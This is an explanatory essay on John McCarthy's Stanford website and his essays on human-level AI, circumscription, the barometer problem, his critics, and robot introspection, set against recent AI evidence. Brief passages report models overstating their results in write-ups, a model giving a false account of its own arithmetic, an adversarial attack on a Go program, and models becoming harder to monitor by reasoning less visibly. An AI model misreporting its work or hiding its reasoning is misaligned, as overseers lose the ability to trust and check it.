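# John McCarthy's Stanford website and its essays on the future of AI

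## John McCarthy and the website

John McCarthy (1927–2011) was an American computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence. From the mid-1990s he kept a personal website at Stanford University. Most of it was technical papers, but it also had essays for lay readers on intelligent machines, a short story about a household robot, and many pages arguing that the material progress of recent centuries can continue.

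The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when McCarthy was teaching mathematics at Dartmouth College and wanted to hold a summer workshop on making computers behave intelligently. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed a two-month workshop of ten men. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), McCarthy said that the project had to have a name, and that the hope of substantial progress in one summer proved "very much over optimistic." His interest in AI also led to two inventions. In 1957, at MIT, he proposed a form of time-sharing, in which many people at terminals use one computer at once, so that a researcher could watch an AI program run and improve it on the spot. In 1958 he invented Lisp, a programming language for handling symbols as well as numbers. He returned to Stanford in 1962, directed its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory from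 1965 to 1980, and received the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, in 1971, according to the Stanford News Service's 2003 press release *McCarthy receives Benjamin Franklin Medal*.

McCarthy's political background is useful context for his essays on progress, in which he is impatient with environmental campaigners. His parents were Communists, and he became a conservative Republican, according to *Biographies of John McCarthy*, a page of links on the Stanford site of Les Earnest, a colleague from the laboratory.

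### The site as a visitor found it

A server at Linköping University in Sweden holds an early copy of the front page, on which the latest date is 14 December 1997. In *John McCarthy's Home Page*, McCarthy wrote that he aimed to get all the papers and many of the notes "into a form reachable from this page." A visitor in 2000 would have seen much the same page. The Japanese bookmarking service Hatena Bookmark quotes the opening of a later version, which describes McCarthy as emeritus from 1 January 2001 and greets returning visitors in the same words as before.

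That greeting led to a "What's new" list for people who did not want to "slog through" the whole page again. Its entries were dated from July 1995, and McCarthy admitted to missing one or two. The link to the progress pages was the second item under the introduction, ahead of any paper on computing. *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for people who knew nothing about the field, was a few lines below.

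The papers came next, each with a sentence or two of comment. The list of published work on AI alone had about twenty, from a 1956 piece on Turing machines to talks given in 1995. McCarthy's comments were often blunt. He wrote that one paper had appeared in "an obscure collection" and that another gave an up-to-date view of its subject except for "what I don't know or have forgotten." Two entries matter for what follows. *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* is a talk from August 1995. *From Here to Human-level AI* is dated August 1996, and McCarthy filed it under papers in progress and used it that November as the basis of an invited talk.

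Further down, the page was more personal. It had book reviews, a politics heading with almost nothing under it yet, a page of advocacy, and essays, about which McCarthy wrote that "some of them are supposed to be funny." He also put up a private file of mathematical and astronomical constants, a large list of other people's websites ("no special recommendations"), and material for a Stanford course called Technological Opportunities for Humanity.

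McCarthy said that certain documents would only ever appear on the Web, and asked other authors to cite them as they would cite print. In the reference list of *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (McCarthy, 2007), he marks his paper *Concepts of Logical AI* as "Web only for now but may be referenced." Several of the essays never went through a journal or an editor, and McCarthy could change them at any time and did. In the abstract of *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, he warns that not all of its opinions are the consensus of AI researchers.

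On *Progress and Its Sustainability*, the front page for the progress pages, McCarthy called them "a spare time activity that I hope will do some good." He invited comments, sometimes changed the text in response, and linked to a critic, Rupert Edwards. A companion page, *What Futures Shall We Make?*, collected McCarthy's own proposals for inventions, including a fully automatic chauffeur for cars, a pill that samples the digestive tract as it passes through, and "skywires," a system of city transport. Demonstrators in the short story arrive by skywire, and a footnote there refers readers to the page that explains the system.

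McCarthy liked to count visitors. The counters on the home page and the main progress page started on 17 October 1995. A crash in September 1998 reset them, and McCarthy restored the totals, minus the hits lost in between. At one point a commercial counter ran alongside the homemade one, and their totals differed. McCarthy was pleased to report that the page on technological opportunities had slightly more visits than the page on menaces. The surviving copies of the site do not preserve the counts, so the size of its readership is unknown.

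### When McCarthy wrote what

McCarthy kept revising these documents, so a single date for any of them can mislead. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* is the clearest case. According to its last page, McCarthy began the file on 23 November 1996 and typeset it on 12 November 2007, which the title page gives as the date of the latest revision. Much of the text is older, since it names the most common textbook "in 1997" and lists the programming languages in fashion "in the late 1990s." But the reference list includes an encyclopedia article from 2003, so McCarthy also added material later. A claim in the essay could therefore date from any time in those eleven years, and the essay's statements about the current state of the field mostly describe the 1990s.

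Copies of the essay add to the confusion about its date. McCarthy deposited a version of *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (1998) in CogPrints, an online archive for cognitive science, on 27 February 1998. When the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil's website reprinted *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000) in February 2001, it gave the original publication date as 4 April 2000. That must be wrong, given the earlier deposit, and is more likely the date of a revision.

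*The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004) is a story about a household robot left with a neglected infant. The surviving text is dated 16 October 2004, 4:56 p.m., at the top. Author Wars lists the story under 2001, which would mean that the 2004 text is a revision. Author Wars is a weak source for this, though a gap of a few years would fit McCarthy's habits.

McCarthy was more helpful with the progress pages, where he often put a dated note in brackets beside a statement that had become outdated. *Sustainability of Human Progress*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the week of McCarthy's death, contains a guess that most of the work dates from the late 1990s and early 2000s. The bracketed notes on the main page date from 1999 to 2003, which is consistent with that guess.

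| Document | Earliest date | Latest date in the text |
|---|---|---|
| *Progress and Its Sustainability* | 4 February 1995, begun | 2003, a note on batteries for cars |
| *What is Artificial Intelligence?* | 23 November 1996, begun | 12 November 2007, typeset |
| *What Futures Shall We Make?* | 14 April 1998, counter started | 2005 or later, since it mentions the film *March of the Penguins* |
| *The Robot and the Baby* | 2001, according to Author Wars | 16 October 2004, date at the head |

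McCarthy was interested in the essays' subjects before any of these dates. He was writing about home computer terminals in the early 1960s, and the Stanford Digital Repository holds an essay on the future of man, McCarthy (1973), in *Technology and the Enhancement of Man*.

### Two addresses

McCarthy's site was in a directory named jmc, his initials, on a Stanford server called www-formal. The server was named after the Formal Reasoning Group, of which he was a member. McCarthy had no plans to move the site, but the home page also gave a "permanent" address, run by the library cooperative OCLC, that would redirect readers if the first address changed.

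A second site later appeared beside the first. In March 2011 McCarthy started Project JMC to make his work easier to approach. He died on 24 October of that year, and the project's team carried on. On their welcome page, written around the time of a memorial celebration at Stanford in March 2012, the team calls the result McCarthy's "new website" and promises to put all his work on it, including his social commentary. The site has its own Stanford host name, again with the initials jmc.

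The old home page is a long first-person list with asides, while the new site presents the same writings on McCarthy's behalf. In an October 2018 capture, its page for McCarthy's *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* has the heading "Father of AI," a summary of the article and a PDF to download. A partial copy of *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that gives the new site as its source has the same revision date as the text at the old address, 12 November 2007, so the essay seems to have moved to the new site unrevised. The new site did not replace the old one, and in 2016 *Biographies of John McCarthy* still linked to both separately.

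The old address still worked in the summer of 2026, nearly fifteen years after McCarthy's death. The page on possible futures was readable there in June and the main progress page in August. It is less certain that the newer site is still up in December 2026, or that it ever held every document from the old one, though its welcome page promised it would.

Some of the material is available elsewhere if either site is down. *The Robot and the Baby* is included in a software package for the programming language Prolog and in the print anthology *Robot Uprisings*. The Stanford Digital Repository has a collection of McCarthy's papers. A separate online archive preserves text files from the AI Laboratory's computer, including a professional biography of McCarthy from January 1983. The progress pages are harder to replace because their calculations are spread across small linked files, and a copy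 of the front page alone leaves out most of the arithmetic.

### Logical AI and nonmonotonic reasoning

Two technical ideas run through nearly everything McCarthy wrote about AI, including the story.

The first is logical AI, in which a program represents its general knowledge of the world, the facts of its present situation and its goals as sentences in a language of mathematical logic. The program decides what to do by inferring from those sentences that some action will serve its goals. For instance, a delivery robot might store three sentences: the parcel is in the storeroom, carrying an object to a place puts it there, and the goal is for the parcel to be in the office. From these, the robot can infer that it should go to the storeroom and carry the parcel to the office.

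McCarthy thought that his December 1958 paper, *Programs with Common Sense*, was probably the first on logical AI, in which the computer's memory holds information about any subject in the form of logic. He distinguished this from a program that proves theorems, which has logic as its subject matter. Lisp suited logical AI because a list can mirror the structure of what it represents. A sum becomes a list that starts with "plus" and continues with the things to be added, and a logical sentence can go into a list in the same way, ready for the program to take apart. Other researchers were building AI on probability or on neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting numerical connections. McCarthy told the Stanford News Service in 2003 that "my approach is the logical approach."

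The second idea repairs a weakness in the first. Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Mathematicians rely on this, since proving a new theorem should not invalidate an old one. Everyday reasoning is nonmonotonic, because new information can make us withdraw a conclusion. In McCarthy's example, we presume that a bird can fly, then take that back when we learn it is a penguin, although nothing we were told earlier was false.

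McCarthy's own method for putting this into logic, which he published in 1980 and applied to common sense knowledge in 1986, has the name circumscription. For the bird it needs three sentences:

- Bird(x) ∧ ¬Abnormal(x) → Flies(x): a bird that is not abnormal flies.
- Penguin(x) → Bird(x): penguins are birds.
- Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x): penguins do not fly.

The program then considers only the states of affairs that fit its facts and contain as little abnormality as possible. Suppose its only fact about Tweety is that Tweety is a bird. Nothing requires Tweety to be abnormal, so Tweety is normal in every state the program considers, and by the first sentence Tweety flies. If we add the fact that Tweety is a penguin, the second and third sentences imply that Tweety is a bird that does not fly, which the first sentence allows only if Tweety is abnormal. The program no longer concludes that Tweety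 flies, and no rule had to be deleted or rewritten. "Abnormal" here means abnormal with regard to flight. A penguin is normal for a bird in having feathers, so a fuller version would keep a separate kind of abnormality for each respect in which things can be unusual.

The penguin is an easy case because someone anticipated it and supplied the third sentence. But a bird may also have a broken wing, be in a cage, or be made of porcelain, and no programmer can list every such exception in advance. McCarthy thought that a large part of what still separated the AI of the 1990s from human intelligence was the problem of how a program could cope with facts that nobody had singled out as relevant.

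## Whether and when machines will reach human-level intelligence

McCarthy was sure that machines would reach human-level intelligence, and he refused to say when. Both positions follow from how he defined intelligence.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." He saw it as a set of mechanisms, only some of which researchers had learned to program, so he saw no point in asking whether a machine is intelligent, yes or no. The programs of the time had some abilities that children develop only in their teens but lacked others that two-year-olds have. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had suggested that all normal people share the same mechanisms and differ in quantities such as speed and memory. McCarthy thought computers, by contrast, had plenty of speed and memory but few of the mechanisms. When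 a person beat a computer at a task, or the computer needed enormous amounts of calculation to keep up, he concluded that the programmers did not yet understand the task.

Human-level AI would be a program that solves problems and achieves goals in the world as well as humans do. McCarthy thought researchers could pursue it either by imitating human psychology or the brain, or by studying the problems that anything trying to achieve goals in the world must face. He worked on the second approach and expected both to succeed eventually: "It is a race, but both racers seem to be walking." A few colleagues believed that more programs of the existing kind, plus a vast store of facts, would be enough. McCarthy agreed with the majority that the field needed fundamental new ideas, so he thought no one could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

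McCarthy was impatient with colleagues who had stopped trying to reach human-level AI. In *From Where AI Is Now to Human-Level AI*, McCarthy (1998) complained that slow progress and commercial demand had led many people to redefine AI so that humans kept the hard parts of the task, and that this particularly harmed students. *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* uses Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example. Deep Blue had no way to represent the fact that it was a chess program, or that it considered many more irrelevant moves than a person does, and its designers had not needed to give it one.

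### The barometer problem

The idea McCarthy most wanted concerned relevance. He used the phrase "informatic situation" for the information a person or program has, together with its ways of reasoning. In a bounded informatic situation, someone has decided in advance which phenomena are relevant. One example is the "blocks world," a standard exercise in AI, in which a program can represent a block as being on the table or on another block, but not as being partly on another block.

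MYCIN, a medical program from 1974, gave advice on diagnosing and treating blood infections caused by bacteria. As long as its users respected its limits, it outperformed both students and working physicians. Its concepts included bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but not doctors, death or events in time. McCarthy pointed out that nobody could therefore tell MYCIN that the last patient with the same symptoms had died.

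People are in the common sense informatic situation, where the facts are incomplete and there is no limit in advance on which ones may matter. McCarthy illustrates this in *From Here to Human-Level AI* with an exam question, taken from an article in the *American Journal of Physics*, that asks how to find the height of a building using a barometer. The examiner wants the student to measure the air pressure at the top and bottom, and multiply the difference, in height of mercury, by the ratio of the density of mercury to that of air. That ratio is roughly 11,000, so the readings for a building 100 meters high differ by about 9 millimeters. But students may give other answers, which someone has to grade.

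| Answer | Some of what a grader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Measure the pressure at top and bottom | How pressure changes with height; the two densities |
| Drop the barometer from the top and time the fall | The law of falling bodies; whether the wall is sheer and the roof accessible |
| Compare the barometer's shadow with the building's | Geometry; that the sun is out and the ground is level |
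| Rappel down, using the barometer as a measuring rod | Ropes and climbing; that a barometer keeps its length |
| Lower the barometer on a string and measure the string | That string bends but hardly stretches |
| Offer the barometer to the janitor in exchange for the height | What janitors know, and what people do for presents |
| Ignore the barometer, count the stories and multiply by ten feet | How tall a story usually is |

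A grading program given only the physics of air pressure can mark the expected answer and no others. To mark an answer that uses the law of falling bodies, s = ½gt², it needs that law and also facts about walls and roofs. It also needs a way to judge accuracy. A barometer takes about 4.5 seconds to fall 100 meters, and a timing error of a fifth of a second changes the calculated height by about 9 meters, so asking the janitor may well be more accurate. To judge that answer, the program needs facts about people. No fixed list of facts is enough, because a student can always think of an answer that depends on something else. Assigning probabilities to the facts does not help either, because someone still has to fix the set of possibilities first.

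Most students give the expected answer. According to McCarthy, they set a boundary on the problem themselves. They know the question comes from a physics course and infer that only the phenomena that seem relevant are relevant. This inference is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new fact can overturn it. He suggested that a program might do the same by applying circumscription to relevance itself, but admitted that formalizing relevance usefully "promises to be difficult." The program would also need what he called elaboration tolerance, the ability to take in a further fact, such as how precisely a stopwatch can time the fall, without starting again.

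Drawing a boundary is risky even for very good reasoners. McCarthy's example was Lord Kelvin, who worked out in the nineteenth century how long a molten earth would have taken to cool to its present temperature. Kelvin got 98 million years, later reduced to between 20 and 40 million, which was far too little. The calculation was correct, but it assumed that there were no sources of heat beyond the ones Kelvin could infer, and radioactivity was still unknown. (Geophysicists now put more of the error down to convection inside the earth, which Kelvin also left out.)

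Today's language models can grade all seven answers. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the often-repeated barometer story is in their training text. But the models also handle many questions that are not famous, and nobody gave them a list of relevant facts or a formal definition of relevance. McCarthy was right that a fixed list would fail. The models got past the difficulty by learning from an enormous amount of text, which was not the method he was working on.

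### Searle, Dreyfus and Weizenbaum

*What is Artificial Intelligence?* names three people who thought AI was a bad idea and gives each about a sentence. McCarthy gives his substantive answers to them elsewhere.

According to McCarthy, the philosopher John Searle held that the idea of an intelligent non-biological machine is incoherent. In his 1980 argument, Searle describes a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a program's rules for manipulating Chinese characters. His replies convince people outside that someone in the room speaks Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the narrow conclusion is that a program can make a computer appear to understand language without real understanding. Searle's target was "strong AI," which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes as the view that a suitably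 programmed computer literally has a mind. McCarthy's one-line summary is broader than Searle's own claim.

McCarthy thought that Searle had confused a program with whatever runs it. Computers often run one program that runs another, and the first does not need to have the second's knowledge. The man in Searle's Chinese room is in the position of the first program. McCarthy thought this would be obvious if people could run other personalities in their heads at a practical speed. But an unaided man might work through the rules at a billionth of the speed of a Chinese speaker, so one second of conversation would take about thirty years.

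Searle had also written that the symbols in the room have no meaning of their own, and that an onlooker could just as well read them as chess moves or stock-market predictions. In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1990) replied that cryptographers know this to be false, because a long enough text has only one interpretation that makes sense. A simple substitution cipher in English, for example, generally has only one solution once it is longer than about 20 letters. Similarly, if someone decides that the Chinese character for "dog" means IBM, it has to mean IBM every time it occurs, and within a few sentences the text stops making sense.

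A defender of Searle can accept all of this and reply that a clever observer could work out what the symbols mean without the system understanding them. McCarthy answered that saying the system "really has" beliefs is optional, and that our evidence that Searle knows English is no better. This leaves open whether the system understands the symbols. The forecast doesn't depend on that question, because Searle grants from the start that the program gives the right replies, and McCarthy defined human-level AI by what a program can do.

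The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the more serious critic, because his objection was about what machines could do. He argued that human intelligence depends on a background of context that may be impossible to spell out in the explicit form a computer needs. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) agreed that the common sense problem was still unsolved but said that this did not make it unsolvable. Science takes a long time. Researchers had formulated the problem in the 1950s, but the idea of formal nonmonotonic reasoning did not come along until the late 1970s.

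Dreyfus had already conceded, in a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, that a catalog of failures does not prove that intelligent machines are impossible. He wanted the optimists to show how a program could either contain the human context or do without it. In a passage McCarthy quotes, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids for years may simply learn typical cases, typical responses to them, and an ability to recognize similar cases. If so, there might be no theory of common sense physics simpler than the list of cases. McCarthy objected that the brothers had not described this ability to recognize similarity, and that it would have to match parts of things as well as wholes.

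That was a fair objection in 1986. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described the two visions in the title as opposed views of what computers could be. The AI of the 2020s came out of the second, modeling the brain. A neural network learns from a huge number of cases and responds to new ones by their similarity to the old, without anyone writing down the theory. So Dreyfus was closer to the truth than McCarthy about what would fail and how people acquire common sense, but McCarthy was right that a digital computer could acquire it too.

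Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on moral grounds. McCarthy reviewed his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* in 1976 and took one of its main points to be that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied making this claim and quoted his own statement that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could reach. He argued that a computer's intelligence would still be alien in some human affairs because its experience of the world would differ from ours.

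McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed most clearly about psychotherapy by machine. By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy saw no objection to it if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that a patient who confides in a machine will learn to think of himself as an object. The second point is about the therapy's effect on patients, so evidence could count for or against it, and McCarthy did not answer it by attributing it to "new left" politics. But Weizenbaum's objection is about what we should do with intelligent machines, and it gives no reason to think they will arrive later or never.

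### "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

In slides dated 23 March, McCarthy (2004) answers "Sure" to the question of whether we will ever reach human-level AI. His reason is that humans can make computers do anything humans can do.

Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI predictions for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, traced this forecast to a 1977 article. In it, McCarthy said that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project," with the Einsteins first, and that it would take "five to 500 years." In 1978 a reporter wrote that he gave the same range for domestic robots. Taken literally, the 1977 version ran from 1982 to 2477 and the 2004 version from 2009 to 2504. Almost nothing could refute a forecast that wide, and 27 years of research had not changed it.

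McCarthy's view of the timing looks better beside his contemporaries' predictions. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

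McCarthy may not always have been so cautious. In 1986 he wrote that his research program had seemed difficult to him since it began in 1958. But Muehlhauser cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Both are recollections from more than twenty years later. Moravec's version is easy to believe, given how much McCarthy had hoped to achieve in a single summer at Dartmouth.

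### Go, the Web and bigger neural networks

The essays also make narrower claims, which are easier to check.

*What is Artificial Intelligence?* calls computers' poor play at Go a "scandalous weakness" that research will overcome sooner or later. McCarthy thought computers played badly because they didn't divide a position into parts, analyze each, and then consider how the parts interact, as human players do. Chess programs don't do this either, but they can make up for it with calculation.

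In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. One neural network proposed moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search tried out the promising lines. Nobody had programmed AlphaGo to divide up the board. DeepMind's researchers reported that in an earlier match it had examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. McCarthy had wanted programs to examine fewer positions, although AlphaGo did far more calculation on each one than Deep Blue.

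So McCarthy was right about the result, but at first he seemed wrong about what it would take. Then in 2023 *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, showed that an attacking program could win more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any person. The attack relied on a ring of stones that KataGo did not recognize as in danger, and human players could learn to use it too. A beginner who thinks in groups of stones would see the threat. KataGo had become superhuman without the mechanism McCarthy described, and in at least this case that mechanism was still missing.

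In 2005 McCarthy listed learning science from the Internet as a goal that AI had not reached. The following year he agreed with Douglas Lenat, the creator of Cyc, a hand-built collection of common sense facts, that programs could not do this because they lacked common sense, and that parsing English was not the main obstacle. On this view, programs needed common sense before they could learn by reading. Language models instead got most of what common sense they have from training on text from the Web.

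McCarthy also thought that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough for human-level intelligence "if only we knew how to program them." Depending on when he wrote this, he meant machines from between 1966 and 1977. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of 1976, had about 8 megabytes of main memory. GPT-2, a 2019 language model that no one would call human-level, has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about 6 gigabytes at full precision. Every success so far has needed vastly more computing power than McCarthy thought necessary, and nothing has happened to support his claim. Someone may still find a method that needs far less, so this does not refute him.

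He was also skeptical about size. In the 2004 slides, he asked whether more of the same would produce human-level intelligence, including computers a thousand times faster and bigger neural nets, and answered "No." The best evidence against this was OpenAI's GPT-3, in 2020. It had much the same design as GPT-2, with more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers, and it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its instructions. But both models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 that can fairly be counted as one of the new ideas McCarthy was asking for, and nobody knows how well the networks of 2004 would have worked at today's size. Still, I think size contributed much more than he allowed.

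In the same slides, McCarthy lists imitation of biology, "e.g. neural nets," as an approach that "should work eventually," provided it became more general. He also grants that a learning system might reach human-level performance without giving us an understanding of how it represents what it knows. That was a considerable concession from someone who had spent more than forty years on logic, and it describes today's models well.

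McCarthy's answer to whether AI has a "Moore's law", like the regular doubling of components on a chip, was a flat "No." He was responding to Ray Kurzweil, who, as McCarthy understood him, thought that AI performance doubles every two years. The evaluation group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models' time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR's March 2025 study put GPT-2, from 2019, at a few seconds, so models needed about eleven doublings to reach an hour, whereas doubling every two years would have given them three.

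METR's tasks are largely software, so the trend is not a law for intelligence in general. The rate is not constant either. The March 2025 study found a doubling about every seven months, with a possibly faster trend in 2024. McCarthy denied that there was any such regularity, but there has been one in software for years. If he reported Kurzweil correctly, Kurzweil's mistake was to predict too slow a doubling.

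### Could a program improve itself?

Good argued in 1959 that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *What is Artificial Intelligence?* discusses the same possibility, that an AI system might raise itself to higher and higher levels of intelligence by thinking about AI. McCarthy answered, "I think yes." He added that AI was not yet at a level where this process could begin, but did not say what that level was.

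Epoch AI, a research group, tested one part of this, the invention of new training methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it reported that two models failed to invent a method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

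Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

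Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different account the following month. In an interview reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. If that means AI helping to build its successors, it has begun, but this is a looser standard than McCarthy's because a program can meet it by writing code to carry out other people's ideas. McCarthy was asking about a program that gets better by thinking about AI, and in Epoch's test the models were still much worse at that than human researchers.

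## Robots that know their own minds but have no wishes of their own

A program that gets better by thinking about AI must be able to examine its own reasoning. McCarthy thought even a household robot would need some capacity for introspection, by which he meant observing and reasoning about its own beliefs, goals and mental processes. He also thought the robot should have no emotions or wishes of its own, and he wrote a short story about what such a robot might do in an emergency.

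### The thermostat's three beliefs

We can ask what a machine believes about itself only if we are willing to say that it has beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. Even someone with a complete listing of a program may need to ascribe beliefs to it, because the program's state at a given moment is usually hidden and a simulation could be a billion times too slow.

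McCarthy's simplest example was a thermostat. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983), an article for *Psychology Today*, quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warned that a control placed on a radiator would "think" the entire room was hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy said the manufacturer could have left off the quotation marks. In his view, a thermostat can believe that the room is too hot, too cold or all right, but it doesn't believe that it is a thermostat. Searle liked this answer enough to put it in a book, and Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the passage.

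McCarthy admitted that nobody needs the word "believe" to understand a thermostat. He included thermostats for the same reason that mathematicians count zero and one as numbers, although nobody would invent arithmetic for those two alone. The word becomes useful for machines whose physical workings few people understand. He imagined a climate control system that knows what each member of a family likes and works out compromises. Someone in an overheated room might guess that the system is keeping the room warm for Grandpa, has mistaken them for Grandpa, or has forgotten their preferences. Each guess suggests a different remedy, and a child could make any of them without reading the manual. Users of language models now reason in much the same way when they ask what the model thinks they want, since they could learn very little from the billions of numbers inside it.

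### What a robot needs to know about itself

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) defined consciousness of self, for a program, as having certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes and state of mind. He treated it as a design problem, asking which of these facts a robot would need to do the jobs people give it, and answered "quite a lot."

McCarthy (1995) sketched a design for such a robot in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose. Part of the robot's memory serves as its consciousness, and the robot can reason only with sentences held there. Its conclusions are added to this part, and older sentences move to the main memory to make room. Sentences about the surroundings also appear there, for instance when someone comes into the room, and introspection adds sentences about the robot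 itself.

McCarthy thought a robot should know the reasons for its beliefs. Most of its important beliefs would come from nonmonotonic reasoning, so it needs to record the grounds for each one and revise the belief when those grounds change. It should be able to answer "Why do I believe p?" and "Why don't I believe p?" It also needs to observe its goals and intentions, keep a journal of what it has done and thought, and know what it could choose to do. McCarthy held that free will consists of understanding one's own choices, so a robot could have it too.

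It is harder than it seems for a robot to work out that it doesn't know something. Suppose someone asks a robot to telephone Mike. If the robot has the number, or knows a way to get it, it can find this out by ordinary deduction. If not, it has to conclude that no amount of thinking will produce the number, so that it stops and asks someone. But contradictory beliefs imply every sentence, including every possible telephone number for Mike. To prove that a sentence does *not* follow from its beliefs, the robot would therefore have to prove that they are consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy's solution, which he adapted from Gödel's later work, was to let the robot assume that its beliefs are consistent. It can then take any state of affairs that fits them, change only Mike's number, and see that the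 result still fits, which shows that its beliefs don't determine the number.

A robot can also have this kind of knowledge about its body. In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) wrote one formula for a machine that knows it will notice when its battery is low, and another for a machine that knows it might not, perhaps because a sensor is broken. He saw little use in a sentence such as "I am aware that I am aware."

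McCarthy expected robots to be better at introspection than people. In a letter to the AI researcher Donald Michie, McCarthy (1990) called people's observation of their own mental processes "very spotty" and guessed that evolution had missed some feasible forms of it. A program can have access to every part of a computer's memory. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2009) pointed out that if consciousness is a special sort of self-knowledge, programs already have perfect access to their internal states, and a properly set up program can report which instruction it is executing. McCarthy also required the program to turn what it found into sentences and reason with them, and he knew of hardly any programs that did.

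Language models have the opposite problem. They easily produce sentences about themselves, but nobody built them a way to look up their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic tested whether they had acquired one in training. Lindsey found the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, added it to the network during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two models that did best, detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident, but when Lindsey had also added the concept to its earlier activity, it often accepted the word as its own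 and made up a reason for it. This suggests that the model was consulting, though not reliably, some trace of its earlier intentions, which is one of the abilities on McCarthy's list.

Language models are weak at answering the question "Why do I believe p?" In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Written reasoning is the nearest thing these models have to McCarthy's journal, and it may be getting less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

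### Penrose, zombies and felt experience

One might object that a robot could have all these facts about itself and still feel nothing. Philosophers call felt qualities, such as the redness of red, "qualia". Harnad (2003), in *Can a Machine Be Conscious?*, equates consciousness with feeling. He thinks that a robot that behaved indistinguishably from us could probably feel, but that we could never be sure it did or explain how or why.

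Another objection applies more directly to McCarthy's design. In *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, Schubert imagines "sensory mimics," people who receive only symbolic statements in place of one of their senses. Such a person might, for example, learn the colors of things and talk about them normally without seeing any. McCarthy's logical robot would learn everything through such statements.

McCarthy mostly declined to argue about qualia. In the abstract of McCarthy (1995), which he revised up to 2002, he says that if the advocates of qualia are right, robots apparently won't need qualia to behave in any way that humans do. That is enough to defend the engineering, but it leaves open whether a robot could suffer, which matters for how we ought to treat one.

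He was more combative with the philosopher Todd Moody, who had written about zombies, imaginary creatures that behave like us but have no conscious experience. In *Todd Moody's Zombies*, McCarthy (1997) complained that Moody first made the zombies behave like humans and then, two pages later, had them express puzzlement about human consciousness. He argued that a real zombie would talk as though it understood consciousness as well as Moody does, and that to do so it would need a "pseudo-consciousness" with all the observable qualities of ours. This is a good reply to Moody, but other defenders of zombies can give up the claim that zombies would be puzzled by consciousness.

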